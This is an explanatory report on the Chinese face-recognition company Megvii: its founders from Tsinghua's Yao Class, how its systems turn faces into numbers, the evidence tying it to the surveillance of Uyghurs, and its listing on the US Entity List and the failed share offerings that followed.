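# Megvii, its founders from Tsinghua's Yao Class, and the US Entity List

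## Who founded Megvii, and how did it become a leader in face recognition?

Megvii is a Beijing company that makes software for recognising faces and other things in images. Three young computer scientists from Tsinghua University founded it in October 2011. Its best-known product is Face++, a platform that outside developers can use in their own apps, and the company also traded under that name for some years. By 2019 investors valued Megvii at more than $4 billion, and most of its revenue came from systems for Chinese cities. In October of that year the US government put Megvii on the Entity List, an export blacklist, saying the company was implicated in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a region in northwest China.

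### The Yao Class

The founders met in the Yao Class, a small undergraduate computer science programme that Andrew Yao started at Tsinghua in 2005. Yao was born in China in 1946, grew up in Taiwan and went to Harvard in 1967 to study physics. His wife Frances, also a computer scientist, introduced him to algorithms, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. He made his name in theoretical computer science, on questions such as the minimum effort a computation requires, and in 2000 he won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. He held posts at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, then spent 18 years at Princeton before leaving for Tsinghua in 2004, according to the Hong Kong Academy of Sciences. His stated aim for the class was to produce graduates on a level with those of MIT and Stanford, according to Tsinghua University's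 *Yao Class* page.

Tsinghua recruits some Yao Class students through the science olympiads and picks others in a second round from freshmen already enrolled in other departments. Sun's *Yao Class Welcomes Freshman 2014* (2014) reports that the class took 30 freshmen that year and that more than 150 from other departments applied. Tsinghua University's *Prof. Yao Hosted Interview for Yao Class Independent Enrollment* (2011) describes Yao himself interviewing candidates alongside a panel of nine faculty members until nine in the evening.

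According to Tsinghua University's admissions guide, *清华大学 2021 年“姚班”“智班”“量信班”报考指南* (2021), the first two years cover foundations and the last two a specialism such as theory, security or machine intelligence. Specialist courses are in English. Each student has a research mentor from the first year and spends a term of the third year abroad and the whole fourth year on research, at places such as Princeton, MIT or Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. In an earlier brochure, Tsinghua University's *计算机科学实验班（姚班）人工智能学堂班（智班）报考指南2019* (2019), one alumnus recalls working from MIT textbooks. Another, Chen Danqi, now a professor at Princeton, says the theory courses are about as hard as graduate courses abroad and give heavy weight to homework. These testimonials come from recruiting material, but the graduates' careers support them. A more recent curriculum, Tsinghua University's *计算机科学与技术专业（计算机科学实验班）本科培养方案*,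 also requires students to understand professional responsibility and ethics.

Of the 407 students who had graduated by the time of the 2021 guide, 355 went on to further study and only 52 took jobs in the computer industry or government. Megvii's founders were exceptions in going straight into business, and Tsinghua University presents the company in the guide as one of the programme's successes.

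### The founders

*Two Yaoclass Alumni Named to 2016 Forbes 30 Under 30 List* (Sun, 2016), a Tsinghua news item, lists all three founders as Yao Class graduates: Yin Qi and Tang Wenbin from the 2006 intake and Yang Mu from 2007. Some accounts call only two of them graduates of the class.

Yin, the first chief executive, came from Wuhu in Anhui province and entered the class at 16, according to Cortese's *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus*. From his second year he was an intern at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, where he worked on face recognition. He co-wrote papers on it for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2010 and 2011, both with Jian Sun, who later headed Megvii's research institute. Cortese writes that Yin graduated from Tsinghua in 2011, but the university gives the year as 2010, which fits a four-year degree begun in 2006. Soon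 after the company began, he left for a doctorate at Columbia University, hoping to learn about hardware, and came back a little over a year later with a master's degree. Yin has since moved on to other ventures, and in January 2026 StepFun, a Chinese developer of large language models, made him its chairman, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026).

Tang became chief technology officer. He was a strong competitive programmer who spent seven years coaching China's training team for the informatics olympiad. His first machine learning project predicted how two social network users were related. Yang ran the cloud computing side of Face++ and the business with phone makers. Cortese says he won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics in 2010, but that contest is for school pupils and Yang had entered university three years earlier, so at least the date must be wrong.

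### How a face becomes a list of numbers

Megvii's researchers published clear accounts of their early systems. In *Learning Deep Face Representation*, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2014) describe the task as finding a function that converts a photograph's pixels into a short list of numbers. The lists should be similar for two photos of the same person and dissimilar for photos of different people.

The software first locates the face and landmarks such as the eyes and the tip of the nose, then crops the image around them. A neural network processes the crop in layers, each of which runs small filters over the previous layer's output and shrinks the result. The final output is the list of numbers. No single number measures a feature such as the length of the nose, and the list is useful only for comparison with other lists. To compare two faces, the software computes the distance between their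 lists, for instance by squaring the difference at each position, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the software reports a match.

The network learns its filters from pairs of photos labelled as the same person or different people. For each pair, Fan and colleagues computed a score D = αd − β, where d is the distance between the two lists and α and β are adjustable constants. They then computed a penalty, log(1 + exp(δD)), where δ is +1 for the same person and −1 for different people. The penalty shrinks when the lists for two photos of one person move closer together, or when the lists for two different people move further apart. Training adjusts the filters over a very large number of pairs to reduce the total penalty. Since lighting and expression vary between photos of the same person, the network gradually learns to disregard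 them. With lists of only eight numbers, it judged 85.8% of pairs correctly on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test built from more than 13,000 web photos, where guessing would score 50%.

Companies can build three different products on such lists, and the evidence about Xinjiang makes sense only if one keeps them apart, because proof that a company sold one does not prove that it sold another. Face verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a bank compares a customer with an identity card. It takes one comparison. Face identification searches for one face in a database of many, as when police look for a suspect in a crowd, and it takes as many comparisons as the database has entries. Attribute classification uses a further model to estimate a trait such as age, sex or ethnicity from the numbers or the image itself, without comparing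 people. A camera system can therefore label a passer-by's ethnicity without anyone knowing who the person is, and a system that finds named suspects may have no ethnicity label.

A small error rate can also do more harm in identification than in verification. Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015), in *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, tested a Megvii system on Chinese identity photos, with a threshold strict enough that only one pair of strangers in 100,000 would pass as a match. The system recognised 66% of the genuine pairs at that setting. One false match in 100,000 sounds safe enough for unlocking a phone, but a police search for one suspect in a database of a million people should return about ten innocent people. If the suspect were in the database, the search would have a 66% chance of finding them, so roughly one result in sixteen would be right. With a database of 1,000 people, the same search would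 produce a false match only once in a hundred searches. Live cameras add many more comparisons. Checking 50,000 passers-by against a watch list of 1,000 takes 50 million comparisons and would produce some 500 false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the people sought. Error rates have fallen a great deal since 2015, but the number of false matches still grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

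### Face++, prizes and investors

Megvii launched Face++ in October 2012, according to the timeline in its *Leader and Practitioner in AI*. Developers could send it an image over the internet and get back an analysis without training a neural network. By early 2016, about 15,000 apps were using it, according to Sun.

Megvii made its reputation in competitions. In 2014 its team came first on three public tests: FDDB, for finding faces in a picture; 300-W, for locating facial landmarks; and LFW, where it scored 97.27%, narrowly beating Facebook. A year later Zhou and colleagues reported 99.5% on LFW, better than people do. But the same paper included the identity-photo test with the 66% result, and they wrote that their "beyond human" system "does not really work as it seems". They had trained it on web photos of celebrities, who tend to be young, smiling and made up, and it failed when an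 identity photo was years old. People could resolve 90% of the cases it got wrong. The prizes are therefore good evidence of Megvii's standing among researchers at the time, but much weaker evidence of how well its products worked in police and railway stations.

In October 2017 Megvii won three titles at a contest based on COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, ahead of Google, Microsoft and Facebook. COCO tests the recognition of objects and people in general, so by then the company's skills went well beyond faces. Megvii relied on Brain++, its in-house system for training neural networks. One component, MegEngine, serves the same purpose as Google's TensorFlow, and Megvii released MegEngine's code to the public in March 2020. Because Megvii's products shared this base, advances in one could carry over to others. In its 2021 listing documents, Megvii wrote that variants of one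 network design, ResNet, ran in Face++, in its identity-checking service FaceID and in its operating systems for cities.

Investment followed, much of it from the Chinese state. The technology news site Synced reported that Guo Feng, a state-owned venture fund, led a $460 million round in 2017, joined by Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant Financial and the manufacturer Foxconn. It also reported that police in 25 provinces were using Face++, which had helped in about 2,000 arrests. Megvii raised another $750 million in 2019 from backers including Alibaba and an investment arm of the Bank of China, according to Pandaily's *Megvii Files For Hong Kong IPO to Drive R&D in AI Technology*. The founders held almost 17% of the shares but kept most of the voting rights. Yiting Sun, in *35 Innovators Under 35*, thought that being in China had given Megvii an advantage, because the government and large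 companies there backed face recognition from the start, while in the West it was mostly used to unlock phones.

### What the 2019 prospectus showed

In August 2019 Megvii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, which required it to publish its accounts. Zhou (2019) reported in *MEGVII Files Prospectus at Hong Kong Stock Exchange* that revenue had grown from 67.8 million yuan in 2016 to 313.2 million in 2017 and 1,426.9 million in 2018. Revenue for the first half of 2019 was 949 million. Losses exceeded revenue, at 3,351.6 million yuan in 2018 and 5,200.2 million in the first half of 2019, but much of the 2019 loss came from a change in the book value of investors' preferred shares. Excluding such items, Megvii made a small profit in that half-year.

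Megvii's main source of revenue also changed. In 2015 it started City IoT (internet of things, meaning networked cameras and other devices), its business in public security, traffic management and other city systems. City IoT grew from about 27% of revenue in 2016 to three quarters in 2018, according to AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, and the number of cities using its systems rose from 30 in 2016 to 112 by mid-2019. Its revenue rose from about 18 million yuan in 2016 to over a billion in 2018. Megvii's other revenue grew about sevenfold over the same two years, but City IoT supplied more than three quarters of the total increase. The cloud business that includes Face++ and FaceID brought in $24 million in 2018, roughly an eighth of revenue, according to prospectus figures in IPVM's *China Enforces Barriers Against Foreign AI and VSaaS Providers*. Nearly all of Megvii's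 revenue came from mainland China, with 4.9% from elsewhere in the first half of 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*.

City IoT, which brought in three quarters of Megvii's revenue, included police work but was broader than that. *Smart Surveillance Startup Applies for Hong Kong IPO* (Zhao, 2019) counted Megvii among the companies that had equipped Chinese police departments for surveillance. Customers also bought City IoT systems to manage traffic and plan the use of city resources, and AVCJ reported that the category included software for schools and kindergartens. The unit's share of revenue is therefore only an upper limit on what it earned from policing.

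The final users are also unclear from the accounts. Most City IoT customers were system integrators, firms that combine equipment and software from several suppliers and install the result for a government body or a company. AVCJ noticed that Megvii recorded the integrator as its customer, not the organisation that would operate the cameras. The revenue figures therefore don't distinguish a sale that ends up in a traffic control room from one that ends up in a police station.

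## What evidence ties Megvii to the surveillance of Uyghurs?

Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang and closely monitored the rest of the population. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, May 2019) estimated that up to one million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were held in "political education" camps. *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2021) cited estimates that 1 million to 1.8 million people had been detained since 2017. Under Chen Quanguo, who became the region's Communist Party secretary in 2016, the authorities built thousands of neighbourhood police posts, installed cameras almost everywhere, and collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Former residents told Human Rights Watch that police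 had detained them or their relatives for having WhatsApp on a phone.

China denies any abuse and says the camps provide vocational training and help fight extremism. Its embassy in Washington said that public cameras in Xinjiang did not "target any specific ethnicity", according to Asher-Schapiro's *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. But in 2022 the UN human rights office called the surveillance "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory", as quoted by IPVM, an American research group that covers the surveillance industry.

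The surveillance of Uyghurs is well documented, but Megvii's part in it is much less so. Whether Megvii did business in Xinjiang, whether it built software to recognise Uyghurs, and whether any police force used that software are separate questions. The evidence is strongest that Megvii built the software and weakest that police used it.

### The Xinjiang police app

Much of the data collected on Xinjiang's residents goes into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that flags people for investigation. Its sources include checkpoints, cameras (some with face recognition) and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seems to run on simple rules. If the person driving a car is not its registered owner, for example, the system prompts an officer to investigate. People can also be flagged for using too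 much electricity or leaving their home district without permission. Officers receive instructions and report back through a phone app. For people flagged at a checkpoint, the app's code lists three possible actions: collect their information, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They read the source code of a version released in November 2017 and rebuilt some of its screens. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see the tasks the app set for officers but none of the data on those servers.

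In its report of 2 May 2019, Human Rights Watch wrote that the app used Face++ to check a person's face against an identity photo, or to compare the photos on two documents. That would mean the app was verifying the faces of Xinjiang's residents. Megvii had told the group the day before that it had no relationship with IJOP. On 27 May it added that, according to its access logs, nobody had actively used the Face++ account in the app's code. Human Rights Watch checked again and found that the Face++ code did not work and was in the log-in function, where it would presumably have checked the official opening the app. The group corrected its report in early June and removed Face++ from its recommendations.

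The correction clears Megvii of the charge that its software matched residents' faces in that version of the app. The app does contain a function for matching identity photos, but Human Rights Watch no longer attributes it to Face++. The South China Morning Post headline on Dai's report, *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*, is a fair summary if it refers only to the app. Human Rights Watch never examined the central IJOP system, which it calls "largely a black box", or the cameras and checkpoints that feed it, so the correction doesn't show whose face recognition those use.

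It is also unclear how the code got into the app, and Megvii said it did not know. Biometric Update's *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system* cites a Bloomberg report that Megvii had a licensing contract with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary built the app. The licence was for uses such as paying bills through government services and unlocking phones. A CETC programmer might have reused code from that licence or signed up for Face++, as any developer could, but both explanations are guesses. Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* says that Human Rights Watch stood by the main points of its report, including its advice to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang.

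### Software that labels faces as Uyghur

A separate accusation is that Megvii was behind software that classifies people by ethnicity. On 14 April 2019, Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that Chinese police were using face recognition that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs based on their appearance" and keeps records of their movements. The quotation comes from *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report by IPVM's government director for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. Mozur named Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk as companies behind the software, in a passage reprinted by Best Practice AI.

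Mozur's report drew on people who knew about the systems and on police purchasing documents. One document, quoted in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’*, came from police in Shaanxi province, who wanted cameras that could tell Uyghurs from non-Uyghurs. That is good evidence that such software existed and that police outside Xinjiang wanted it. The evidence about Megvii in particular is weaker, because the passage names the company only as one of a group and doesn't connect it with a police force or a contract. Megvii has since denied ever developing such software.

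A test report that came to light in December 2020 makes the denial hard to accept. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes the report, which is dated 8 January 2018 and marked confidential. It covers a joint test of whether products from Megvii and the telecommunications company Huawei worked together. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied its "dynamic" face recognition software, which analyses faces in live video. Huawei's testers checked dozens of what they called basic functions of Megvii's system, including a "Uyghur alert", which they recorded as "passed". The software also passed for "ethnicity" in a separate part of the report on face attributes.

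IPVM found the document on Huawei's European website through a Google search. Harwell and Dou (2020) report in *Huawei reportedly tested facial recognition software that could identify minorities* that Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked for comment, but that both companies acknowledged it was real. Harwell and Dou write that the system could scan faces in a crowd, estimate each person's age, sex and ethnicity, and set off a Uyghur alarm that could flag the person for police.

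Huawei replied that the report "is simply a test and it has not seen real-world application". IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain, and later reported only a general statement from Huawei that it opposed discrimination and was investigating. Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander".

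The document shows that in January 2018 Megvii's software had a function for recognising Uyghurs, and that Huawei's testers judged it to work. The function is unlikely to have been there by accident. Healy points out that an ethnicity classifier has to learn from thousands of faces that people have labelled as Uyghur by hand, probably over thousands of hours, so it does not emerge from ordinary face recognition. The testers' phrase "basic functions" also suggests that it was a standard feature rather than one made for the test. But the document does not mention anywhere the system was in use, so it is not evidence that any police force bought the function or switched it on. Huawei's online marketplace offered a joint product with Megvii that the companies had tested together, but IPVM could not tell whether it was the same one.

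In June 2019, Megvii filed a patent application, brought to light by IPVM in January 2021, for a way to correct wrongly tagged pictures in a database of faces. The tags could include ethnicity, with the options Han (China's majority group), Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown. According to Healy, Megvii added that the system could connect directly to face recognition already built by the police, and several of the company's other patents mention "minority" or "ethnicity" detection without naming Uyghurs.

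Megvii said the wording was "open to misunderstanding" and that it would withdraw the application. ProPrivacy's *Huawei and other Chinese tech firms filed patents for AI tech* quotes a longer statement, in which Megvii said that the ethnicity tags would come from third parties and that the invention would only correct them. This is possible, because software could fix a wrong tag by finding other photos of the same person and copying their tags, without classifying ethnicity itself. Companies also patent many things they never sell, so the application is weaker evidence of a product than the Huawei test. But even by Megvii's account, its engineers were planning for customers who kept databases of faces sorted into Uyghur and non-Uyghur.

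BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* contains Megvii's fullest response. The company told the BBC that it "has not developed and will not develop or sell" software that labels people by race or ethnicity, and conceded that in the past it had "lacked appropriate control of our marketing, sales, and operations materials". That might explain a careless phrase in a brochure or a patent, but it doesn't explain how a function that Megvii says it never developed could pass a technical test.

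### What the police asked for

SenseTime, Megvii's main rival, applied for a patent a month later with the same five ethnic categories. Both companies may have had the same customer in mind, because China's police had been asking for ethnicity detection for some time. In a 2017 draft standard for face recognition in surveillance systems, the Ministry of Public Security listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions. The ministry never published that draft, according to Healy, but a similar national standard issued the same year specified "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group. A local standard from 2020 specified a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that a person belonged to a given ethnic group. Healy calls it a Xinjiang standard, but the number in its title, 4403, is the administrative code for Shenzhen.

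These standards class ethnicity detection as "recommended", though one supplier of the documents advised readers to treat that as mandatory. IPVM found 12 projects from January 2018 to October 2019, all outside Xinjiang, in which police and other public bodies required Uyghur detection in their tenders. The buyers included the police department of Gansu province and a court in Guangxi.

The 2017 draft required only 70% accuracy. Suppose one passer-by in a thousand is Uyghur, as might be the case in a city far from Xinjiang, and a system classifies 70% of Uyghurs and 70% of everyone else correctly. For every 100,000 people, it would raise about 30,000 alarms, of which only 70 would be for Uyghurs. So the alarm could have "passed" the Huawei test without being reliable. An unreliable alarm could still harm the Uyghurs it picked out and the many others it wrongly flagged.

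The police standards are indirect evidence against Megvii. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that any company selling video surveillance to Chinese police would have to meet their requirements, including ethnicity detection. Charles Rollet of IPVM made the same argument to Asher-Schapiro. It applies to Megvii because police in many provinces used Face++, and it helps explain the Huawei test by showing that Megvii had a commercial reason to build the function. But this is an inference from the market. IPVM wrote that the tenders do not make clear who supplied the software, and a buyer could have taken face identification from one company and ethnicity detection from another. Biometric Update names Dahua, Hikvision and Yitu as companies that helped write the standards, but not Megvii.

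### Megvii's business in Xinjiang

Megvii was looking for police customers in Xinjiang by 2017. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, translated Chinese articles on AI in his ChinAI newsletter. One issue, *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, describes Megvii making "a big splash" at a fair for police and counter-terrorism equipment in Urumqi, the regional capital, in August 2017. Ding adds that Megvii had "apparently" become an official technical support unit of the Public Security Video Laboratory in Xinjiang.

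The regional police department and a state quality supervision bureau set up the laboratory so that police could test video analysis for "maintaining stability", according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *East Turkestan Transformed Into the Testing Ground for the Security State* (2017). It is less clear what a technical support unit did. Haiyun Data, a company working on lip-reading software, held the same title, and some 650 companies took part in the fair. Ding himself cautions that it is hard to tell what happens at such shows. If the title was genuine, Megvii had a formal link with the Xinjiang police in the first year of the mass detentions, but that would not show that it had a contract to carry out surveillance.

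In *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China* (Newlines Institute, 2020), the anthropologist Darren Byler writes that Megvii developed tools for "smart camps", and connects these with the camps in which Uyghurs were held. Byler's source is a Chinese market report from September 2017. Byler translates the Chinese term as "camp" or "barracks", so the report may well have been about military bases. Byler also had to correct the article, which had first attributed to Megvii an admission about Xinjiang that SenseTime had made. A more useful endnote reports that a Megvii vice president, Xie Yinan, denied that the company was involved in "controlling locals" but acknowledged sales to police across the country. Byler cites a Chinese news article from December 2017 as evidence that these sales included Xinjiang.

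Megvii has since confirmed that it did business there. When the US government listed the company in October 2019, a Megvii representative said there were "no grounds" for it, and that projects in Xinjiang had brought in around 1% of revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019 (Elegant, 2019, *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist*). One per cent of 2018 revenue is roughly 14 million yuan, or $2 million. By comparison, Healy puts the Xinjiang surveillance contracts of the camera maker Dahua, one of the biggest suppliers, at nearly $1 billion over several years.

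The figure reasonably supports the argument that Megvii did not depend on Xinjiang and was not one of the main builders of surveillance there. But in giving it, Megvii also acknowledged that it had projects in the region in 2018, during the mass detentions. The company did not say who the customers were or what the software did. Systems sold earlier could still have been running in 2019, despite the lack of revenue that year.

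The main limitation of a revenue figure for Xinjiang is that it doesn't show whether police used Megvii's software on Uyghurs elsewhere. Any revenue from the 12 tenders that IPVM found would have been counted under other provinces. Sales through partners also complicate the figure, since most City IoT customers were system integrators. If an integrator based in Beijing used Megvii's software in a project in Kashgar, Megvii might have recorded the sale under Xinjiang or Beijing, or might not have known where the software ended up. The company has not explained how it counted such sales.

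### What was public when

When the US added Megvii to the Entity List on 7 October 2019, there was little public evidence against the company. The New York Times had named it among the makers of Uyghur recognition software, and Ding had written about the fair and the police laboratory. Human Rights Watch had withdrawn its claim about the app four months earlier. The 2017 national standard was in force, but it did not mention Uyghurs or Megvii. The company gave its figure for Xinjiang revenue only in response to the listing.

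IPVM later published stronger material: the tenders and the draft police standard in November 2019, the Huawei test in December 2020 and the patent application in January 2021. In December 2021 the Treasury asserted, without citing evidence, that Megvii's main Chinese subsidiary had created "customized" software for the surveillance of ethnic minorities, including a program that could recognise Uyghurs and send automatic alarms to the authorities. This description is close to the Huawei test, which the State Department had already mentioned in its annual human rights report, based on press coverage, so the Treasury may have been repeating the same source. Megvii called the allegations "ungrounded", according to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions DJI and AI firms including Megvii*.

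More recent investigations have focused on other suppliers. The Associated Press (2025) traced how American companies helped build China's surveillance state, and the research group C4ADS (2026) found American and Taiwanese technology in plans for Xinjiang data centres from 2024 and 2025. The Huawei test report therefore remains the most important document on Megvii. The test took place 21 months before Megvii was added to the Entity List, but the public learned of it 14 months after the listing.

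## Why did the United States put Megvii on the Entity List, and what followed?

The Entity List names foreign companies, agencies and people that may receive American goods, software and technology only with a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which define what needs an export licence. BIS began the list in 1997 to keep US exports out of foreign weapons programmes, but it added Megvii over human rights.

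### The rule of 9 October 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 parties in China. Twenty were police bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies: Megvii, its rivals SenseTime and Yitu, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and two smaller firms, Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin.

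The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so any single department can block either.

To add a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, is involved now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and the committee can list a company for the risk alone, without showing that it has done anything yet. The law also exempts rules that add companies to the list from the usual notice and public comment, so Megvii had no formal chance to respond beforehand.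 A listed company can ask to be removed.

The committee found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy and that the companies were "enabling" those activities. It gave the same reason for all 28 entities, that they had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The rule contains nothing about what Megvii sold, to whom or when. The entries for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin each include an address in Xinjiang, but Megvii's lists only its Beijing office.

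The committee is required to have facts but not to publish them, so their absence from the rule doesn't prove that it had none. Huawei's test of Megvii's Uyghur alert was not yet public, and it is unknown whether anyone on the committee knew of it.

### The replies

According to Elegant, Megvii said there were "no grounds" for the listing, blamed it on "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology", and said it would take this up with the US government. *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban* (Lai and Lv, 2019) quotes the company's complaint that the decision lacked "any factual basis". That is a fair criticism of the published rule but a weaker defence of Megvii's conduct, since the company never said what it had sold in Xinjiang.

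China's foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, said that Xinjiang had no human rights problem and called the accusations "total nonsense", according to *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed* (Ma and Wang, 2019), a report in the state-owned China Daily. The technology news site TechNode reported that the Xinhua news agency saw the listing as an attempt to hinder China's development, while the American group Freedom House applauded the listing and asked for more.

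The announcement came days before US and Chinese officials were due to resume trade talks, though the Commerce Department said the two were unrelated. The choice of entities fits more than one motive. Slowing China's AI industry was probably not the only aim, since the list included the Altay police, but listing several of the country's leading AI companies was bound to affect that industry too.

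### What the listing restricts

Under the listing, anyone exporting an item subject to the EAR to Megvii needs a licence, even if other Chinese buyers can get the same item without one. The requirement also covers reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within China. The usual licence exceptions do not apply. BIS considers applications on their merits for a few categories, mainly equipment for detecting explosives or protecting people from chemical and biological agents. All other applications face a presumption of denial, meaning BIS will refuse them unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to.

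Items "subject to the EAR" include anything in the United States and American-made goods anywhere in the world. They also include foreign products if enough of their value comes from controlled American parts or if they are the direct product of certain American technology.

The EAR mostly do not apply to published information and software, so Megvii's researchers could still read American papers and download open-source tools such as Google's TensorFlow. The rule also did not stop Americans from buying Megvii's products or investing in the company.

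Renting chips was another gap, since a company can use them in a foreign data centre without having them shipped to it. BIS has narrowed this gap for all Chinese companies, not only those on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

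### Could Nvidia still sell Megvii a Tesla P4?

The 2018 test of Megvii's software with Huawei used the Tesla P4, an Nvidia processor for running trained neural networks. Suppose Megvii ordered a hundred of these processors in November 2019.

Nvidia would first have to work out whether the chips were subject to the EAR. Any it shipped from the United States were, but for chips made in Asia that never entered the country, it would have to check their American content and the technology used to produce them. A Reuters report published in the Oman Observer, *Goldman evaluating role in China’s Megvii IPO after US blacklist* (2019), described the ban as covering high-powered chips from Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm.

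Nvidia would then check Megvii's role in the sale. The requirement applies if Megvii is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. Ordering through a distributor in Shenzhen would not avoid the requirement, because Megvii would still be the end user.

For most Chinese buyers, the answer would now depend on the chip's export classification, the code that determines which countries it can't be exported to without a licence. Megvii's licence requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, so the code could affect only how BIS reviewed the application. A processor is not among the detection and protective equipment that gets case-by-case review, so Nvidia could apply but should expect a refusal. The rule did let through goods already on their way to a port on 9 October, and it did not require Megvii to give up chips it already had.

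If a system integrator, the usual buyer of Megvii's city systems, instead bought the same chips to run Megvii's software for the police in Gansu province, Megvii's listing would not require a licence, because Megvii would be neither the purchaser nor the end user. The rule therefore restricted Megvii's own laboratories and servers more than the surveillance systems that used its software. The United States also listed the police bureaus in Xinjiang, which closed this route there, but it stayed open in the rest of China, where the known tenders for Uyghur detection came from.

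### The lost Hong Kong offering

In its Hong Kong prospectus of August 2019, Megvii had warned investors that trade restrictions could stop it from buying goods and technology, giving as an example Huawei, which was added to the Entity List that May. Megvii still expected to go public at the end of November. Goldman Sachs, a joint sponsor of the offering with Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, said the day after the US announcement that it was evaluating its role "in light of the recent developments".

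Export law did not require Goldman to withdraw, since underwriting shares is not an export. But the US government had just accused Megvii of helping to repress a minority, which was likely to put off investors. *China's Megvii kick-starts IPO on Shanghai's Star Market* (Tudor-Ackroyd, 2021) reports that Megvii paused business to talk to customers and suppliers, then let its Hong Kong application lapse in February 2020. It adds that banks and overseas investors were likely to stay away from a blacklisted company. The Hong Kong market was otherwise open to Chinese technology companies, and Alibaba raised about $11 billion there in November 2019. The failed offering is the clearest harm that being put on the Entity List did to Megvii.

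A month after the application lapsed, Megvii made its MegEngine software open source. The timing suggests that the listing may have influenced the decision, and Chinese companies were then looking for alternatives to American software. But Megvii had developed MegEngine before the listing and had used it for years. The listing had not cut the company off from TensorFlow or other open-source tools. It mainly restricted hardware, which MegEngine could not replace.

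### Four years of trying in Shanghai

Megvii turned to Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology companies, in January 2021. Its application passed the exchange's review that September but stalled at registration, the last step before a share sale. *旷视科技就这么没了* ("Megvii is gone, just like that"), a contributed opinion column on the Chinese business site TMTPost (2026), puts the wait at 38 months and the withdrawal in November 2024. Tech Buzz China's *YIN Qi (印奇)* (2026) dates the withdrawal to December.

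The Entity List does not explain this second failure well, because a share sale in Shanghai did not depend on American banks, and CloudWalk, another face recognition company on the list, went public there in 2022. The TMTPost column points to regulators' repeated questions about Megvii's dealings with its shareholders. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant together owned 29.41% of Megvii. Ant was also a customer, but Megvii's sales to it fell from 25.66 million yuan in 2018 to 22,200 yuan in 2020.

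Megvii's losses of 14.6 billion yuan from 2018 to mid-2021, part of which were only on paper, probably did not help. The wait also hurt the company. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and drew investors towards language models, but Megvii, according to the column, could neither raise money to change direction nor alter the business plan it had submitted to the regulator.

### The later American lists

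In December 2021 the US Treasury put Megvii on its list of Chinese military-industrial complex companies. Americans may not buy or sell publicly traded securities of listed companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026). This is narrower than the ban on all American investment in Megvii that some accounts describe. The measure also does not freeze the company's assets, according to AI Analytics (2026). Megvii had no publicly traded shares, so the immediate effect was small, but the ban would have kept Americans out of the Shanghai offering. GGV Capital, an American venture capital firm that had backed Megvii, later said it would sell its stake.

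The Pentagon added Megvii to a separate list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States in January 2024 and removed it a year later, as Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DoD's list* reported. The list's main direct effect is on Pentagon contracts, and it does not ban trade. The ban on buying directly from listed companies began in June 2026, after Megvii had been removed.

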